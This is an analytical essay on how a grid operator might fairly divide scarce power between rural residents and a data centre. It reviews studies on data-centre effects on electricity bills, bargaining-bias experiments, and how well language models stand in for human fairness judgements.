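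In 1981 Ronald Dworkin described a man who cultivates a taste for champagne and then needs more money than others to be equally satisfied. Dworkin thought that justice doesn't require society to pay the difference. He wanted to equalise resources and hold people responsible for the tastes they identify with. A city customer might say that wanting city-standard power at the end of a long line is a taste of this kind. That argument is fair when applied to someone who has just built a holiday home there, but much weaker for a family that has farmed there for generations and can't easily leave. The residents who accept outages have the opposite of an expensive taste, so the company would give them less power if it tried to make everyone equally satisfied. Their low expectations wouldn't reduce their share if it divided resources equally.

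### Filtering preferences

In his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*, Goodin distinguished two ways to keep objectionable preferences from determining a decision. An output filter blocks certain results regardless of what people want, as a bill of rights does. An input filter removes certain preferences before anyone adds them up, and Goodin argued that respect for people can itself justify this.

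The Pittsburgh researchers used something like an input filter. *WeBuildAI* explains that they didn't show participants a recipient organisation's type or address, because either could suggest its clients' race, gender or age and bias the answers. This kept prejudice out of the models without anyone having to judge which participants were prejudiced. But it also removed information that might have mattered for good reasons. For example, participants couldn't tell the software that they thought a shelter for families should come before one for animals.

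Input filters work less well for the rural residents. If the company deletes their answer of 2 as adaptive, it still needs a number, and whoever picks one is no longer measuring the residents' preferences. Using the suburbs' 6 assumes that outages are equally bad in both places, when they may be worse for people who depend on an electric pump for water.

The main objection to filtering preferences is that it brings back the designer's values, which consulting stakeholders was partly meant to keep out. Baum makes this argument about measurement in general. An environmentalist who drives fast holds two conflicting views about driving, and a designer who records only her behaviour or only her opinions has chosen between them. Filtering can also be patronising. A resident who likes the quiet of a dark evening might reasonably object if an engineer decides that she can't mean it.

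One reply is that leaving answers unfiltered is also a choice. The company wrote the question, and its record of poor service shaped the answers. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of later work by Baum, says that ethics is needed to distinguish good attempts to influence society's values from bad ones. An operator who takes the residents' answer of 2 at face value benefits from having lowered their expectations, even if nobody intended it.

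Goodin replies that some limits follow from the reasons for consulting people. In *Democratically Binding*, he argues that whatever justifies counting votes also rules out a vote for genocide. This is convincing for extreme cases, but it doesn't show how bad an hour without power is for someone used to outages.

The company could also ask the residents to approve the filter. They might agree in advance that spoiled food and missed treatment should count at a standard rate, regardless of how much anyone says they mind. Using a filter they had approved would be less open to the charge of paternalism than relying on an engineer's correction, although years of bad service may have lowered the standard they would agree to.

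Giving these residents better information and a trial year of reliable power is preferable to editing their answers, because it leaves the final judgement with them. In the meantime, an output filter is a useful safeguard. If the regulator guarantees the district 15 megawatts, the residents get that power whether or not they have learned to ask for it, and the data centre's owner can see the rule and argue against it.

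## Whether the groups disagree about values, interests or facts

The grid company may not need to weigh the groups against each other if they disagree only because one of them is misinformed. Suppose the residents oppose a plan because they expect it to add $30 a month to their bills, while the data centre's owner expects no increase. If both sides trusted an estimate of $2, the dispute might end.

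Disagreements that come from self-interest need a different remedy. Each group may read the same estimate and sincerely conclude that a fair allocation would favor it. An impartial procedure, such as asking people to judge a case before they know which side they are on, can reduce this bias, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because both groups still want the same megawatts.

Neither remedy would resolve a difference of values. Two people could agree on every figure, have nothing to gain, and still disagree about whether years of poor service give a village a stronger claim than a company that paid for its own connection. A company that misjudges why the groups disagree will waste effort, for instance by publishing more data for people who already accept it.

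### Whether data centres raise household bills

The best-documented factual dispute is about household bills. Utilities and regulators, not AI systems, decide who pays for the grid, but the groups involved are much the same as in the grid example.

In November 2026 CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reported that rural households with lower incomes bore a disproportionate share of these costs. The report draws on a study in *Nature Energy* by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), they analysed demand and grid projects on four large US networks over the six years to 2025, using records of roughly 4,000 built and planned data centres. In 2025 the growth of data centres led to $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs. Data centres paid 38% of this, and the other 62% fell largely on residents.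 Fengqi You blames rules that divide costs by past consumption, because data centres that haven't been built yet have none.

The 62% covers residents in general, so it does not show how much more the rural poor paid. A burden can also be disproportionate when everyone pays the same amount, since an extra $10 a month is 0.4% of income for a household on $30,000 a year and 0.1% for one on $120,000. The total does not translate directly into a monthly bill either, because utilities usually recover the cost of a power line over decades. Bot Mutiny gives no margin of error for the 38% and names no funder.

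Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded mainly by electricity companies. They argue that new demand can lower prices because much of a grid's cost is fixed. A network that costs $100 million a year adds 10 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour if it delivers 1 billion kilowatt-hours, but 8 cents if it delivers 1.25 billion.

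Comparing states directly could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state. Fibre-optic cables mostly follow those highways, so states with more of these highways attracted more data centres. The plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices once the analysis allows for population and economic output. They estimated that 10% more data centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%, and that the growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered them by about 6%.

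The link between highways and data centres is fairly weak. Its test statistic is 7.8, below the usual rule of thumb of 10, although a test designed for weak links still ruled out a price increase. Highways also attract warehouses and factories, and the method would attribute to data centres any effect those buildings have on prices beyond what economic output captures.

*Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), by Kiran Garimella's team at Rutgers University, compares household bills near data centres with bills elsewhere. It covers 22,834 local areas in 24 states from 2014 to 2024, with 2,277 data centres. Bills averaged $164 a month and were $2.09 higher where a data centre had opened, but this result was only borderline significant. The difference fell to $0.90 when the team compared areas with similar earlier bills. Across whole utility territories, the level at which regulators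 set rates, the estimate was $0.35 higher, or $2.00 lower when the team gave larger utilities more weight. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. Garimella names no funder and summarises the answer as "Mostly Not. Yet."

The consultancy E3 reviewed 11 studies and interviewed four experts for *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), and found no evidence that other customers had subsidised data centres. An earlier E3 study of Amazon sites in four utility areas had found that each site paid on average $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. Beer, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies they reviewed show only correlations and that costs could shift onto other customers in future. The Data Center Coalition funded the review and read it before publication, though E3 describes the conclusions as its own. The coalition's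 members include large technology companies, data centre developers and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026).

### Why the estimates differ

A data centre can pay all its own costs and still raise electricity prices for everyone else. PJM, whose grid covers all or part of 13 eastern states, runs auctions that pay power plants to be available at times of peak demand. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day in one auction to $269.92 in the next. Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the rise to growing demand, mainly from data centres. For a household that accounts for 2 kilowatts of peak demand, that half adds about $7 a month if the utility passes it on in full. The household would pay this increase without subsidising the data centre, which pays the same high price for its own capacity.

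The Rutgers method would probably miss an increase like this. If the auction adds $7 to every bill in the region, comparing bills near a data centre with bills 100 miles away shows no effect. Rutgers acknowledges that a local comparison cannot isolate regional costs. A comparison between states has a similar weakness if customers in one state pay for growth in another. Feng and You report that residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help to pay for upgrades linked to data centres in Virginia. Watten and colleagues looked for effects across state borders and found none, but their test was weak. The data in both studies end in 2024, before customers began paying the higher auction price.

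Other studies fall between these results. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, describes a working paper by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They estimated what prices at 42 utilities would have been without 385 data centres. New data centres raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour between 2020 and 2025, about 4% of the total rise. The increases came from centres that rent space to other businesses, and the researchers found no discernible effect from big technology companies' own centres. An MIT working paper estimates the effect on residential rates at 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

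Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found that doubling a utility's data centre capacity was associated with a 0.62% rise in residential prices. The increase appeared mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities. Cooperatives supply much of rural America, so a national average may understate what rural households pay, although municipal utilities also serve many cities.

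Forecasts are much higher. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. Building new gas plants near the data centres reduces the increase to 0.92 cents, while exempting data centres from shared transmission costs raises it to 1.87 cents.

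The table converts the results into a monthly effect for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours and pays $164.

| Study | What it estimates | Effect on the monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | Growth in the average customer's state, 2019–2024 | About $10 lower |
| Rutgers | A data centre opening in the area, 2014–2024 | Between $2.00 lower and $2.09 higher |
| Ryu and Hiatt | A doubling of the utility's data centre capacity | About $1 higher |
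| Rana, Kaps and Netessine | New data centres at 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | $1.70 higher |
| Zhou and colleagues | Announced Texas projects, by 2030 | $16.40 higher |

Data centres have probably had only a small effect on the average US household's electricity bills so far, and it is not clear whether they raised or lowered them. Residents who fear a large increase and owners who cite the past could both be right, because the residents are talking about 2030 and the owners about 2024. In a brief on their paper, Watten and colleagues warn that prices could rise if shortages of turbines and transformers make new supply expensive, or if data centres never use the capacity that utilities build for them.

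An estimate's funding is a reason to check it, but not to assume the opposite is true. The industry funded a review that found no subsidy. Advocacy groups funded a study that estimated residential customers had already paid $38 million towards three planned Amazon data centres in Mississippi by March 2026, according to Developments Today's *Hidden Costs of the AI Boom*. Both findings could be accurate, since a sponsor can influence the result just by choosing the question. One of the academic researchers, Netessine, was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, but the researchers received no funding from the companies they discuss.

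Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the figures. *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, from the environmental group NRDC, calls claims about rates "as much a matter of perspective as math". Suppose households pay $100 million a year for a network. A data centre arrives, adds $40 million in costs, pays $50 million and uses half the electricity. The households now pay $90 million, so the owner can truthfully say the data centre has lowered their bills. But if everyone paid the same rate per kilowatt-hour, the data centre would pay $70 million, so the households can say they are giving it a $20 million discount. Whether a customer should pay the cost it adds or its share of the total cost is a question about values.

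### One case file, two views of fairness

People often find the evidence for their own side more convincing. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues measured this effect in the 1990s in experiments that gave students 27 pages of material from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and delay cost both sides money. If they failed, the plaintiff got what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar to the students.

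Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the judge's award and wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. An accurate guess earned a bonus, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. In the first experiment, the plaintiffs' guesses still averaged $14,527 higher than the defendants', and their estimates of a fair settlement averaged $17,709 higher.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues told some students their roles before they read the file and others only after they had read it and written down their judgements.

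| When students learned their role | Gap between their guesses of the award | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading | $6,936 | 6% |

Learning the role later reduced the gap by 63%. The bias seems to arise largely while people take in the evidence, so a neutral report will not remove it if each side already knows which conclusion it wants.

Rural residents can't read a file without knowing that they are rural residents, so the grid company could not copy this procedure exactly. In a later experiment that is more useful to the company, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff asked students who already knew their roles to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the gap between their guesses was $4,674, compared with $21,783. Telling students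 about the bias had no such effect. The experiment had only 49 pairs playing for a few dollars, so a company should expect less from the exercise when the losing group goes without power.

The bias also appears among professionals. In a study of Pennsylvania school districts, Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked union and school board presidents which nearby districts were comparable to their own for setting teachers' pay. The districts the unions named paid $711 a year more on average than those the boards named. Strikes were more likely where the two lists differed more. Groups arguing over electricity bills can also choose their comparisons. A data centre's owner can cite the highway study and the residents can cite Feng and You, and each can sincerely believe its own choice is more relevant.

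### Disagreement about principles

People also disagree about fairness for reasons other than self-interest. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) tried to separate self-interest from views about fairness in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, an experiment with 96 students at a Norwegian business school. Each student chose how much money to invest, and the researchers randomly assigned each student a rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled the investment. They then paired the students and asked each one to divide the pair's combined earnings.

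For example, Anna might invest 200 kroner at the high rate and produce 800, while Bjørn invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. They have 1,000 kroner to divide.

| Ideal | Anna | Bjørn | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 500 | 500 | 43.5% |
| Shares in proportion to the investment, ignoring luck | 667 | 333 | 38.1% |
| Each keeps what they produced | 800 | 200 | 18.4% |

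Many students kept more than any of these ideals would allow, so the researchers could not infer a student's ideal from one decision. Their statistical model assumes that each student balances income against staying close to an ideal, and that the ideal stays the same across pairings. Since each student divided money in more than one situation, the researchers could estimate how common each ideal was and how much weight students gave to fairness. A student who switched ideals to suit the situation would not fit the model, so the percentages are less certain than their decimal places make them look.

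No ideal had a majority, even among students at one school. On the grid, location resembles the rate of return because it is largely luck for residents who were born there. Someone who thinks luck shouldn't affect what people get would want the company to compensate households for a long line with high losses, but not for choosing to run a heated pool. Someone who thinks people should keep what they produce would give more weight to who paid for the line.

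People can disagree about a fair allocation even when they have no personal stake in it. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden asked members of the public in the United States and Norway, who could not gain from the choice, to divide money between two workers they would never meet. The Americans accepted more inequality than the Norwegians.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) studied how people without AI expertise judge the fairness of an AI system. They held individual sessions with 26 people representing potential credit applicants. The participants used a prototype and a standard German dataset of 1,000 applicants to choose which features mattered for fairness, rank them, match them with fairness measures and set the largest difference they would accept. They explained their reasoning aloud as they worked.

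Groups can agree on the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is fair, because they measure fairness differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for credit, 60 of the men and 40 of the women can repay, and the lender approves exactly those people. The system passes a test called equal opportunity, which requires that qualified applicants in each group have the same chance of approval. It fails demographic parity, which compares the approval rates of whole groups, because the women's rate is 67% of the men's and a common legal standard requires at least 80%.

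AI specialists often apply one fairness measure to a few legally protected features such as gender. The participants in Luo and colleagues' study considered many other features, chose different measures for different contexts and sometimes wanted to design their own. Their limits on acceptable differences varied but were stricter than those specialists usually set. The sample was small and qualitative, so the results cannot show how common any view is among borrowers. The participants had no real loan at stake, but they all judged from the borrower's side, so their disagreements are hard to attribute to opposing interests. An engineer who wanted to apply the borrowers' criterion would have had to choose among several.

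### What opinion surveys can separate

Surveys show that many Americans worry about data centres, but most questions mix facts, interests and values. Consumer Reports' *Inside the Energy Affordability Crisis* reports that 78% of 2,146 adults surveyed in November 2025 were at least somewhat concerned that data centres would raise energy prices. That concern is mainly a belief about facts, and evidence could change it. About half also said that utility companies' profits affect what they pay for energy, and 28% called profits the biggest factor. A household could therefore blame its utility more than the data centre for its bill.

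In a March 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities. They might object to the noise, water use or effect on bills, or think their community should have a say. Someone who would welcome the same building in the next county is probably protecting an interest, while someone who would oppose it there too may have a principle or a factual worry. The national figure doesn't show how many opponents are of each kind.

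These results are national averages and do not compare rural with urban residents. That comparison matters because Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber expect future disputes over sites to be increasingly in the least densely populated places. They also found that developers do not systematically choose poorer communities, so a rural community's objections may have little to do with poverty. Even with separate rural figures, a survey only about construction would be weak evidence of residents' views on a shortage, because they could oppose a new data centre and still agree to share power with one that already employs their neighbours.

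### How much each cause explains

Disagreement about facts explains little of the conflict on the hot afternoon. Both sides know the two claims and the size of the supply, and the four division rules still produce four different allocations. A dispute over whether the data centre could run on its generators would be factual, and an inspection could settle it. Disagreement about facts explains more of the conflict over bills, especially future bills, but facts alone can't determine what share of a network's fixed costs a new customer ought to pay.

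The bargaining experiments suggest that self-interest can account for more than half of the gap between opposing sides, at least when the same case file contains arguments for both. That proportion may not hold in a dispute over a power network, where people have had their interests for years. The Norwegian results make it likely that values explain some of the disagreement, since people differed about principles even after the researchers allowed for selfishness. None of these experiments involved a rural district and a data centre, so any precise division of this conflict into values, interests and facts would be a guess.

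A study of the actual groups could measure how much of their disagreement comes from values, interests or facts. Researchers would ask residents and data centre staff on the same network how they would divide the 100 megawatts, then give a random half of each group an independently checked account of outages, costs and backup generators. Some people in each half would also list the weaknesses in their own side's case before everyone answered again. Suppose the residents first wanted 38 megawatts for the district on average and the staff would give it 12, a gap of 26. If the shared evidence reduced the gap to 22 and the list of weaknesses reduced it to 9, disagreement about facts would explain 4 megawatts of the gap and self-serving bias at least 13. The remaining 9 could reflect values or bias that the exercise failed to remove. Asking the same people about a dispute they have no stake in,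 such as two foreign towns sharing a reservoir, would help distinguish the two.

The researchers should also report how much people disagree within each group. If some residents wanted 20 megawatts for the district and others wanted 40, an average of 30 might represent hardly anyone, and software built to follow it would apply a criterion that no resident had chosen.

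## Whether a language model can speak for a group

Surveying residents takes weeks and can't cover every possible layout of a network, while a language model can answer thousands of questions overnight without tiring. Parashar and colleagues, who used one as the judge in SEED-SET, add that unbiased experts are expensive and hard to find for little-studied questions. A survey of real people can still replace the model. A grid company could use a model to narrow a million layouts down to 20 and then ask residents about those.

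A proxy could be called reliable if it follows the criterion written for it, if its answers stay the same when irrelevant details change, or if it answers as the group would. A proxy can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose the residents' prompt tells the model to put avoiding outages first, and the model always picks the plan with fewer outages, however the tester words the question. If the prompt's author misjudged the residents, they might prefer slightly more outages and much lower bills.

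If the criterion is precise, a few lines of code could apply it perfectly. A language model is more useful when the criterion is vague or incomplete, but then the company has to know whether the model fills the gaps as the residents would.

### SEED-SET's own checks

Parashar and colleagues checked robustness on the fire-rescue task, not the power grid. They tried five values of temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), three OpenAI models, and three prompts, two of which ChatGPT had made vaguer. They scored the resulting test cases with their own formula, which adds chemical damage to the risk of spread. The average score was 5.23 with the original settings, 5.40 across temperatures, 5.26 across prompts, and 5.37 across models, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 in each case.

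This is good evidence of stability on that task, and some evidence that the models followed the criterion, since the formula measures what the prompt specified. But the scores measure what the search found, so two models could disagree about many individual pairs and still score equally well. The task was also fairly easy to judge, because the criterion favoured more of both quantities. On the grid, better service for rural areas usually costs more, so judges have more room to disagree. No people took part, so the check doesn't show whether a group would agree with the answers.

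The researchers' travel comparison comes closer to that third test. They used a dataset of real trips between Sydney and Melbourne, showed the language model 12 travellers as examples, and asked it which of two profiles was more likely to prefer flying. They then compared the profiles it picked with those of real air travellers.

| Average | Real air travellers | Profiles the model picked |
|---|---|---|
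| Travel time | 125 | 115 |
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 |
| Waiting time | 47 | 87 |
| Household income | 42 | 63 |
| Combined cost of time and travel | 114 | 153 |

Travel time and party size were close, but waiting time was nearly double. Parashar and colleagues attribute the gap to the simulator, which produced long waits too often and was not adjusted for the skew in real incomes. That is plausible, but it means the comparison cannot separate the simulator's errors from the model's. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model predicted any particular person's choice. Even someone's actual choice of a plane over a train reveals little about what they think is fair.

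### Pirates and their treasure

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments of fairness with those that 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, had given in 2024. Each person imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items, and judged ten ways of dividing them. Some said whether their share was acceptable, while others said whether they would keep it or swap with another pirate. The researchers put the same questions to each model in the same order, collecting 1,500 responses per model.

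A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. In this literature, it is proportional if each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total value as they see it, which is different from dividing megawatts in proportion to claims. In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at $241, their own share at $58, and the other three shares at $17, $73 and $93. A quarter of the total is $60.25, so the pirate's share is slightly less than proportional, and the pirate envies two of the others.

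Some sets of items can't be divided without envy, so theorists also use weaker standards. This pirate's share is envy-free "up to one item", because removing the best item from either of the larger shares would leave that share worth less than $58. A share is proportional up to one item if adding a single item would bring it to a quarter of the total value. The maximin share is the most a pirate could guarantee by sorting the items into four piles and taking the worst pile.

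The table shows how often people and three of the models accepted divisions that met each standard.

| Standard met | People | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-70B | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 97% | 82% | 100% |
| Proportional | 66% | 64% | 58% | 47% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 19% | 42% | 1% |
| Proportional up to one item | 48% | 21% | 42% | 1% |
| Envy-free up to one item | 39% | 22% | 34% | 4% |

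Most of the models were stricter than people. They nearly always accepted envy-free divisions but rarely accepted divisions that met only weaker standards, which people accepted almost half the time. On a real network, a strict proxy could reject every feasible plan for sharing two repair crews among three villages, even if the villagers would have accepted one. Han and colleagues warn that such strictness could block agreements that would leave everyone better off.

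The models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time. Stronger models did no better. Phi-4, a small model, had the highest agreement, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, reached 61%. No model could have matched everyone, because people disagreed. If three people in four accept a share, a model that always accepts it matches 75% of them. But the models' most common answer also differed from people's most common answer on 18% to 40% of the questions. DeepSeek-70B came within 8 percentage points of people's acceptance rate on every standard in the table, yet matched only 63% of individual answers.

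The models also traded differently from people. When a swap would have benefited both sides, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. A substantial fraction of people accepted swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. A model speaking for the residents might therefore refuse a sacrifice that real residents would make for their neighbours.

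Wording affected people's answers as well as the models'. People judged 73% of the shares acceptable when asked directly, but wanted to keep only 31% when offered a swap. For GPT-5.6-Terra the figures were 30% and 26%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25% to 46%. A proxy meant to imitate people should therefore change its answers when they would, rather than be perfectly stable.

Han and colleagues tried to close the gap by fine-tuning two models (training them further) on 1,190 of the human answers. Phi-4 became more accurate on the questions about acceptable shares, but only because it answered yes to every one. The other model, Gemma-3-27B, lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the swap questions. The researchers conclude that the existing datasets are too small, and they do not rule out fine-tuning.

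These results show how models judge fairness by default. The researchers didn't describe the individual participants to the models or give them a group's criterion, and a model with that information might be a better proxy. The task also left out need, merit and past disadvantage, which are central to the dispute between the district and the data centre.

### Equality of outcome

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) had four models act as the planner instead of a recipient. They gave the models ten problems that people had answered in an earlier study and asked for the fairest division 100 times per problem.

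In such problems, an equal division can leave everyone worse off than an unequal one. Suppose one person values items A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving C to the first person and A to the second, and throwing B away, leaves each with 35. Giving A to the first person and both B and C to the second leaves them with 45 and 65, which is less equal but better for both.

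People often chose equality anyway. In one problem, a perfectly equal division was their most common answer, at 33%. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. A proxy is supposed to report the group's views, including those a philosopher would reject, even if somebody who dislikes waste might prefer the models' answers.

The result changed when the models chose from a menu. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal option more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude usually picked it too, but the other two models hardly ever did. This suggests that GPT-4o and Claude had trouble finding equal divisions, and not just a weak concern for equality. Hosseini and Khanna report that the models tended to hand out items one by one to whoever valued them most, and made logical errors. The menu result is mildly reassuring for SEED-SET,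 which asks GPT-4o to choose between two finished outcomes, but a tester who asked the same model to draft a fair plan might find that it expressed different values.

Telling the models to care about equality helped little. GPT-4o responded best, but still produced equal divisions only about 17% of the time. All four models are now old, and their successors may handle the arithmetic easily, but Han and colleagues' results with GPT-5.6-Terra suggest that better reasoning alone doesn't bring a model's judgements closer to people's.

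### Imitating a demographic group

A company without a written criterion might tell a model to answer as, say, a 58-year-old farmer in the district. Researchers call this silicon sampling. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested it with four models on two large surveys, one of Americans and one of people in 63 countries. They compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics.

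On the American survey, the best language model predicted 59% of individual answers correctly, the same as the table, while an ordinary statistical model predicted 62%. On the international survey, the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse than the table. The language models were much better at estimating how a whole population's answers were distributed, especially when the researchers asked for percentages instead of a single answer.

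The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

Other researchers find that simulation flattens the differences within a group. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) describes this as a regular pattern when a model has only demographic information, and *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers cover a narrower range than real ones. A model can make this error while also exaggerating the differences between groups. Suppose four rural residents rate a plan 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and four suburban residents rate it 3, 5, 7 and 9. The averages are 5 and 6, and where people live explains about 5% of the variation. A model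 that answers 4 for every rural resident and 7 for every suburban one triples the gap between the groups and removes all disagreement within them. A newer method, presented in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026), recovered more of the real spread than several alternatives.

An experiment about housing is the closest parallel to a dispute over a data centre. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared eight models with 843 Americans who said whether they would support an affordable-housing development two miles away or an eighth of a mile away. The effect of moving it closer differed between homeowners and renters by −0.285 on the study's measure. One model came close, with a difference of −0.242, and the other seven did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. But asking models to give reasons before answering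 changed between 21% and 35% of the key comparisons, so even a good match on average may depend on the format of the question.

Accuracy also varies between groups. *SimBench* (2025) found that models simulated particular groups less accurately than the general population, although it used questions on which groups differ most. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore where simulation worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents and much worse for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

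Evidence on rural people is scarce. Chen and colleagues told the models whether respondents to the international survey lived in urban or rural areas, but they chose their sample to cover countries, not to compare urban and rural respondents. A grid company shouldn't assume that a model imitates rural residents as well as it imitates the general public.

### Models built from interviews

Demographics leave out a lot of what matters in a power shortage. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that a language model can't distinguish between people with identical profiles. It would simulate the same answer for two 70-year-old neighbours with equal incomes, even if only one relied on an oxygen concentrator.

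Richer information about people helps a language model simulate them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their own answers, the simulation would match 68% of that person's answers.

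The interviews may not be necessary. Human–AI Coevolution's *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* lists 83% for interviews alone, 82% for survey answers alone and 86% for the two combined. A long questionnaire would be much easier for a grid company to run than interviews.

Accurate answers to individual questions can still add up to a misleading picture of the group. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues themselves warn that simulations may misrepresent how attitudes correlate. Suppose half the residents would accept higher bills and half want a second power line. If they are the same people, half the district supports paying for the line, but if the two views are unrelated, only a quarter does. A simulation could get both halves right and still mislead the company about how many residents would pay for the line.

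### Prediction and permission

Even a proxy that predicted the residents' answers perfectly would not automatically have authority to speak for them. An opinion poll that forecast an election exactly would not justify cancelling the vote, because voters use elections to give people power and take it away, which a forecast cannot do. Similarly, if a model accepted a deal on the district's behalf, the residents themselves would not have committed to anything. Residents who speak for themselves can also reject the question, attach conditions or change their minds after hearing from the data centre's engineers.

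People already act on predicted wishes, as when relatives say what an unconscious patient would have wanted. As a defence of using a model, this comparison works better for future residents, or for people an organisation has no practical way to reach, than for current residents, who can answer for themselves. A careful guess at the views of people who can't be asked is probably better than ignoring them, as long as somebody is responsible for the guess and others can challenge it.

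The permission a company needs also depends on how it uses the answers. Using them to search for test cases requires little permission, because people still judge the results, as SEED-SET intends. Reporting simulated answers to a regulator as "the residents' view" would be misleading unless the company said where they came from. A proxy should cast a binding vote only if the person it represents has consented and can inspect its answers and withdraw that consent. The participants in Pittsburgh came close to this when they trained and reviewed models of themselves. But 40 volunteers can authorise only their own models, so the district's other residents would still not have consented.

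Consent can matter more when a model is accurate, because a good model of the residents could predict the smallest supply they would accept without protest, which would help the data centre's negotiators. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* acknowledges reasonable fears that others could co-opt people's likenesses, and reports that Park's team put guardrails in place. A grid company would need similar limits on who could question its simulated residents.

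### A validation study for a grid

A study on the actual network could test whether a proxy answers as the residents do. Researchers would recruit 400 adults at random from the rural district and 400 from the suburbs, and ask them all to compare the same 40 pairs of outcomes, described in terms such as hours without power and monthly bills. With 400 answers per question from each group, they could estimate the share of the group that prefers each outcome to within about 5 percentage points. Two weeks later, everyone would answer half the questions again to show how consistent people are. For the data centre, the researchers would ask the managers who can make commitments for the company, since its staff's preferences may differ from the company's.

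The researchers would choose the models, prompts and pass marks before seeing any answers. They would test a proxy given only a written criterion, one given each person's demographics, and one also given that person's answers to other questions. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) recommends checking the difference between groups as well as each group's average, trying several prompts, and comparing role-play with asking the model to estimate the group's answer.

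Evaluators should also compare the proxies with methods that need no language model, such as an average of nearby districts or a weighted sum fitted to half the residents and tested on the rest. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that averaging neighbouring countries estimated national opinion more accurately than simulation did.

Invented results show why one accuracy figure would not be enough:

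| Method | Individual answers matched | Rural support for a plan | Gap between rural and suburban support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents themselves | 80% (when asked again) | 55% | 10 points |
| Weighted sum | 70% | 54% | 9 points |
| Demographic proxy | 68% | 56% | 30 points |

The proxy estimates rural support almost perfectly, but its estimate of the gap between the groups is three times the actual gap, so a company that relied on it would expect a far worse conflict than it faced. The weighted sum takes less computation and estimates both individual answers and the gap more accurately.

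The researchers should report results separately for the questions that divided residents, because agreement on easy questions can hide failure on hard ones. They should also recruit extra people who depend on electrical medical equipment. If such people make up 3% of adults, a random sample of 400 would include only about 12 of them.

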